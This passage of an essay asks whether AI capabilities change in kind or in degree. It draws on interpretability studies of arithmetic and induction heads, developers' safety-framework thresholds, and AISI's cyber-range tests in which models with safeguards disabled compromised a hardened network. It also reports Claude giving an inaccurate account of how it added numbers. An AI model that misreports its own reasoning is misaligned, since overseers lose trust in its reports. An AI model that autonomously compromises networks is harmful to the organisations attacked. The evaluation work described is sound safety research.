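Memorising and trigonometry differ in kind, just as memorising and carrying do. The new method took about 8,000 passes to form, but the scores did not reflect this until the old method stopped interfering, when they jumped. An evaluator who dated the new method from the jump would have been thousands of passes late. It would also have been wrong to conclude from the steady internal change that the network had merely improved, because a new kind of mechanism can form gradually.

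Restricted loss could not have been used to predict the jump, because calculating it requires knowing which frequencies the network will use once trained. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when a jump will happen. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) have since done this for a different circuit in a simplified setting. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, they found that the training time before the circuit appears grows with the square of the input length.

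### Induction heads

That circuit is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern by finding an earlier example of it. If a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the one before it. The two heads also work on random tokens, so they carry out a procedure and don't just reproduce common phrases.

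*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 transformers over the course of training. It measured how much a model learned from its context by comparing the model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with at least two layers, the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve showed a small bump. The models also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", as expected of a model that copies earlier patterns.

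Models with one layer formed no induction heads, which normally need an earlier layer, and learned little from context. Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that a head could match on the previous token as well as the current one. With this change, one-layer models made the same gain in learning from context as deeper models, and deeper models made it sooner. In small models built only from attention heads, switching off the induction heads removed almost all learning from context. For large models, the evidence is mostly that induction heads form at the same time as learning from context improves, and it comes from only about 15 points in training. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a more general change, such as learning to combine layers, could have caused both.

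Two separate changes in attention can also look like one. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about a billion parameters and compared the formation of induction heads with another well-known change, in which heads start directing much of their attention to the start of the text. In the models trained on one of the two datasets, the changes occurred at training token counts that differed by a factor of 10 to 20, and one was gradual while the other was sudden.

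Baherwani and colleagues tested the cause of a jump more directly by copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the Pythia checkpoint just after a jump into the one just before it. The earlier model then showed the ability. No single head accounted for the gain, because the task needed several patterns at once, such as one head attending to the previous token and another copying. The earlier model therefore already had the other parts it needed, but its attention was spread almost evenly over the text instead of focused on the relevant tokens.

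### How larger models add

Large language models, which learn arithmetic from ordinary text, don't seem to use the small network's tidy method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for most of its arithmetic, and 91% of them matched a recognisable rule of thumb. One neuron, for example, activated on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180.

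Together, rules like this can produce an exact answer. For 226 − 68, a rule for answers between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule for answers ending in 8 reduces them to 158, 168 and 178, and another for answers below 165 leaves only 158. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, rather than to zero, because the other rules still supplied part of the answer.

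They also followed Pythia 6.9B through training to see whether these rules had replaced an earlier method. The rules accumulated gradually, and at every checkpoint accuracy collapsed when the researchers switched off the rules that applied to a sum. The model's progress was therefore quantitative, at least over the period they studied. But they started at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, so they would have missed any earlier change of method that made the model good at it.

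*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mixture in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal features estimated the sum as near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1. An evaluator who relied on this explanation would have credited the model with the wrong method.

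The rules are at least general enough to work in more than one format. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that three Llama 3 models each had a core of neurons that handled the same calculation as plain arithmetic, as Python code and as a word problem. Sometimes a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected over 97% of such failures in addition and subtraction. The researchers conclude that the failures came from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But these neurons help to write the answer, so copying their activity may have supplied the answer rather than just repaired that state.

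### A stricter meaning of "emergence"

Results like these led the complexity scientists Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) to propose, in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, that AI researchers stop using "emergence" for sudden or surprising scores. They would reserve the term for cases where a model succeeds at a task because it has formed, abruptly or gradually, a new, simpler internal description. They compare this to how an engineer can predict the flow of water through a pipe from its pressure and density, without tracking individual molecules. Similarly, by their definition, a network has an emergent capability only if a few internal quantities explain what it does, without the details of its individual parameters.

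They list five conditions and ask for at least some of them. The modular-addition network makes a useful test case.

| Condition | What has to appear | In the modular-addition network |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | A new organisation as the system gains parts | Not shown, since the change came with longer training |
| Criticality | A rapid change that brings a new organisation | Partly, since the score jumped but the organisation formed gradually |
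| Compression | A simpler internal representation that the model uses | Yes, five frequencies replace thousands of stored sums |
| Novel bases | A new internal "alphabet" for regularities | Yes, sines and cosines |
| Generalisation | Skill from one task that helps with different tasks | Not shown, since the new sums belong to the same task |

By this standard, the small network qualifies, but a jump caused only by exact-match scoring does not. "New capability" therefore means a new way of producing answers, which scores alone do not establish.

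Llama's arithmetic is harder to classify, because the definition sets no threshold for how much simpler the description has to be. About 3,200 neurons handle the roughly half a million possible additions with answers up to 1,000. That is a large saving if we count neurons, but no saving if we count parameters, because each neuron has thousands of them. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious about such cases. They discuss a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to have formed an internal picture of the board, and note that later researchers described it as another bag of heuristics.

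Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues for using "emergence" much more broadly. Havlík holds that neural networks show genuine emergence, as in physics and biology, because their abilities come from many simple parts acting together and nobody can derive them from the individual neurons. But Nanda and colleagues did derive a small ability from a network's parts, though it took a lot of work. Havlík's criterion would also apply to almost everything a large network does, so it can't help an evaluator tell a new ability from an old one.

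### Is emergent intelligence still unproven?

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as using simple internal concepts to solve a broad range of problems, often by adapting a concept through analogy. Physicists, for instance, reuse the inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator contains many efficient routines but can't adapt one into another, so it is capable but not intelligent. In September 2025, Krakauer and colleagues called emergent intelligence an "unproven feature" of language models.

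One of their reasons was that apparent abilities might depend on memorised examples. The ARC-AGI-3 scores and the matrix-multiplication proof of 2026 largely remove this concern, since no model could have memorised a solution that nobody had found. ARC-AGI-3's scoring also limits trial and error, which captures part of what Krakauer and colleagues mean by doing more with less.

These successes don't show what happened inside the models, which the definition depends on. A model could in principle have achieved them with a vast collection of narrow rules. The internal evidence so far concerns much simpler skills. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also became active in astronomical tables, columns of costs and academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal from the journal's founding date. When the researchers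 replaced the feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model thus reuses one component in very different settings, but this falls short of analogy because it does the same addition in each, without having to adapt anything.

Better evidence would come from a concept that a model uses in two different subjects, such as gravity and electric charge. The model would be reusing the concept if disabling one internal component damaged its reasoning in both subjects, and changing that component shifted its answers in both as the theory predicts. Another test is suggested by an experiment in which people and monkeys formed the same pattern of brain activity while learning a task. The monkeys needed long training, but a spoken instruction could produce the pattern in people within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues, who describe the experiment, say nobody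 has demonstrated this in a language model. A researcher could explain a new rule to a model in one sentence, give a copy of the model hundreds of examples instead, and compare the resulting internal representations.

It is therefore still fair to call the mechanism behind the strongest models' answers unproven. This is a weaker objection to calling the models intelligent, because people judged one another's intelligence from behaviour long before anyone could record neural activity. If breadth, novelty and economy of effort count as evidence of intelligence in people, they should count for models too, even though they don't show which mechanism is responsible.

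### When are two mechanisms the same?

Inspection of large models is still very incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. They studied a substitute network that imitates Claude imperfectly, so they had to check each finding on Claude itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. If a search of a small model finds no sign of a mechanism, the mechanism may be absent or the search may have missed it.

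Even with a complete record of a network, an evaluator must still choose how to describe it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the method of analysis made networks trained to multiply modulo a prime look messy. Earlier researchers had seen activity at every frequency and thought these networks used a messier method than the one for addition. In arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. Labelling each number by its exponent turns multiplication into addition, and the network's activity becomes simple again. An evaluator using the original labels would have reported a difference in kind between the two networks, although both add angles.

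Researchers have also described how models do ordinary addition in several ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the models in which Nikankin and colleagues had found heuristics, along with a newer Llama. They describe numbers as points on a spiral that repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, and addition as rotation, much as in the small network. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of neurons that produce the hundreds, tens and units. These accounts may largely overlap. For example, a neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 follows a rule of thumb, repeats its response every 10 steps and helps produce the units digit. Still, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, which is where a rotation and a set of rules would differ most.

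A description can also fit merely because it is flexible. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested for this by fitting their spiral to numbers in a scrambled order. The scrambled version had no effect when they patched it into the model, so the real one captured something the model used.

To say whether a newer model has a new mechanism, an evaluator needs a criterion for when two mechanisms are the same. An evaluator can reasonably compare the models' intermediate results, such as an estimate of the sum or its last digit, and check that changing them has the same effect in both models. Requiring the same neurons would be too strict, because two training runs can put the same method in different places. Comparing answers alone isn't enough, since memorising and adding angles give the same answers on the training questions. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) describes a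 tool that could help by matching internal features across checkpoints of one model and showing which appear, persist or vanish during training.

Even this criterion depends on how finely the evaluator divides the steps. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings produces networks with different circuits for modular addition, but argues that one abstract algorithm underlies them all. Two such networks differ in kind at the level of circuits but not of the algorithm. For a claim about capability, the useful level is the most general one that still predicts which new problems each model will get wrong. Memorising and adding angles remain different at that level, because only the network that adds angles can answer sums it has not seen.

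## Capability thresholds in AI safety rules

At least one AI developer's safety rules distinguish an increase in an existing danger from a new kind of danger. A developer's safety framework lists abilities that could cause serious harm, sets thresholds for them, and commits the company to precautions once a model crosses one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is "High" if it could "significantly increase existing risk vectors" for severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is "Critical" if it brings a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent.

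OpenAI's framework covers three areas. OpenAI must put safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical threats | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a regulated or new biological one without human intervention |
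| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth a capable mid-career engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Is a superhuman research agent, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

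These definitions follow the distinction only loosely. "New" describes the threat, and a model could create a new threat by doing something old more reliably. A model that made a biological agent without human help would be Critical even if the agent were already regulated. The last entry in the table depends partly on speed. OpenAI also requires the harms it tracks to be "net new", but an outcome can qualify because nobody could previously achieve it at that scale or cost.

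The cybersecurity definition was still in force in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated it. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It said it could not rule out a Critical rating for an unreleased model called Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* supplements the 2025 framework by covering legal duties, and uses thresholds of training computation set by law.

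OpenAI took precautions because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, before it had evidence that it was. This reverses Macphail's approach of assuming no difference, which makes sense when overlooking an ability could lead to deaths and a false alarm would mostly cause delay.

### The Zero Energy test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes results on its hardest network so far, which has stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared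 with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions the public can use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that nobody was defending the network, that it was smaller than most company networks, and that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively began where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The test therefore provides little evidence about breaking in from outside. If all three models had the same head start, it doesn't explain why only the Astra models succeeded.

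An attack on a network is a long chain of steps, so small gains in reliability per step can produce large gains on the whole task. A change from no successes to no failures may therefore not reflect a new kind of ability, even though it looks like one. Suppose the task has 30 steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and a model makes 12 attempts.

| Success per step | Chance of completing all 30 steps | Chance of failing all 12 attempts | Chance of succeeding in all 12 |
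|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 99% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 4% | 59% | Almost zero |
| 95% | 21% | 6% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 74% | Almost zero | 3% |
| 99.9% | 97% | Almost zero | 70% |

Raising reliability from 80% to 99% per step is enough to turn a task a model almost never completes into one it usually completes. The AISI result alone therefore doesn't show that Astra has an ability Sol lacks. Twelve successes in a row suggest a very low error rate, well below 1% per step on these assumptions, so the difference between the models would be large even if it were only one of degree. Real attacks don't fit these assumptions exactly, because a model can notice a mistake and try again, and some steps are much harder than others.

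In an earlier AISI test, the gap between models looked much larger in pass-or-fail scores than in steps completed. The test used a network called The Last Ones, which had 32 steps and a planted route. AISI found in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With that average, if Opus had been equally reliable at every step and stopped at its first failure, it would have finished about one run in five and had about a 9% chance of failing all ten.

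Sol also had partial success on other security tests. The testing company Irregular asked both models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the hardest group. Sol was not the first model to find new flaws, since the most severe ones it found had also turned up in tests of its predecessor, GPT-5.5, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

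However, the gains were uneven. On the Rasch model's scale, Astra's lead over Sol was about 2.3 on the easy challenges and about 1 on the medium and hard ones. A single increase in ability should produce more similar gains across the groups, so something may have helped Astra particularly on the easy challenges. Without the number of challenges in each group, we can't tell how much of this difference is due to chance. Sol's nearly equal scores on all three groups suggest that the human-assigned difficulty labels don't match what is difficult for a model.

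The best evidence for a new kind of ability is AISI's report that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. But those ranges all had a planted route, so models had less need to investigate. To learn whether this behaviour was new, an evaluator would have to check whether Sol also tried it on Zero Energy but did it badly. Thesis9 adds that, according to AISI, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

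Four further pieces of evidence would help.

| Evidence | If Sol was only less reliable | If Sol lacked a necessary ability |
|---|---|---|
| Where its failed runs stopped | At many different points | Repeatedly at the same obstacle |
| Many more attempts, with larger budgets | Occasional success | No success |
| Starting Sol from later stages that Astra had reached | Success becomes gradually more likely | Success appears only once the obstacle is behind it |
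| The same network with a planted route | Frequent failures | Much better results, if finding a route was what it could not do |

No single row would be decisive. Runs would also stop at the same place if one step were very hard rather than impossible, but then the extra attempts would produce a few successes.

AISI could support OpenAI's Critical rating without settling any of this. The definition covers models that can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal, and the Astra models did so in the simulation. A critic could object that the head start kept the attack from being truly "end-to-end", as the definition requires. That objection is about the test conditions and would apply even if Astra's ability were entirely new.

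### Faster progress

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for the speed of progress. In the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause (summarised in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR read the private version during an 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's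 models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In the first week of November, Anthropic said in the S-1 filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports. In its amended S-1 of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

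Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the previous pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders cannot check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The confidence interval is too wide to show whether the rate is above or below two. Because Anthropic's rule includes expected progress, the company can act without first establishing which it is.

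METR's central figure comes from an index that puts every model on a single scale. A steeper line on that scale means only that models are improving faster, which is not by itself a new kind of ability. But acceleration makes apparent jumps more common. If a developer releases a model every six months and progress doubles in speed, each release improves on the last by twice as much, and more abilities will go from failure to success between releases.

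A one-off jump in a trend gives more reason to look for a new method than a change in slope does. The research group Epoch AI found both when reasoning models arrived. These models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, although several smooth curves fitted the data about as well. Missing models can also make a change in slope look like a one-off jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single step at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that adding its unreleased models shows continuing acceleration.

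Rules that cover only new kinds of ability can miss a dangerous increase in degree. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement avoids part of this problem by including a measure of speed, but it requires progress at five times the 2024 rate, so a developer whose rate of progress had only doubled would not meet it.

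### Should safety rules use the distinction?

When deciding whether a model needs safeguards, a developer can mostly ignore whether its capabilities are new or just stronger than before. A company whose network is compromised suffers the same harm whether the attacking model used a new skill or used an old one more reliably. Some of the worst risks involve nothing new, such as a model that helps many more people make a known biological weapon.

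Recent attacks support this view. In November 2026, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can find and exploit old weaknesses on a far greater scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September and that none exploited new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

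Developers also have to decide quickly. OpenAI reached its August decision on Astra after a few days of evaluations. Showing a difference in kind could take hundreds of training runs or a detailed study of the model's internals. A developer that waited for proof of a new mechanism before adding safeguards would usually act too late.

The distinction matters more for forecasting. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. If they succeeded because of a steady gain in reliability, AISI could have anticipated the result from data on individual steps. Suppose a model's error rate per step halves with each release, from 20% to 10% to 5%. Its chance of completing 30 steps rises from 0.1% to 4% to 21%, and an evaluator could predict about 47% for the next release. If success depended on an ability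 that earlier models lacked altogether, evaluators could not have predicted it from those models' step-by-step results, and the developer would have needed safeguards ready before any test showed the danger.

The reason Sol failed also affects what evaluators should test next. If Sol failed only because it was unreliable, then Sol and other models at its level might succeed given enough attempts, and evaluators should retest them with the largest budget an attacker could afford. The danger might then have existed since Sol's release in July, at least from anyone able to get around its safeguards. If Sol lacked a necessary ability that Astra has, extra attempts would reveal little, and evaluators would do better to look for other tasks that this ability makes possible. These might include research problems outside cybersecurity, since forming hypotheses and building tools are useful in many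 fields.
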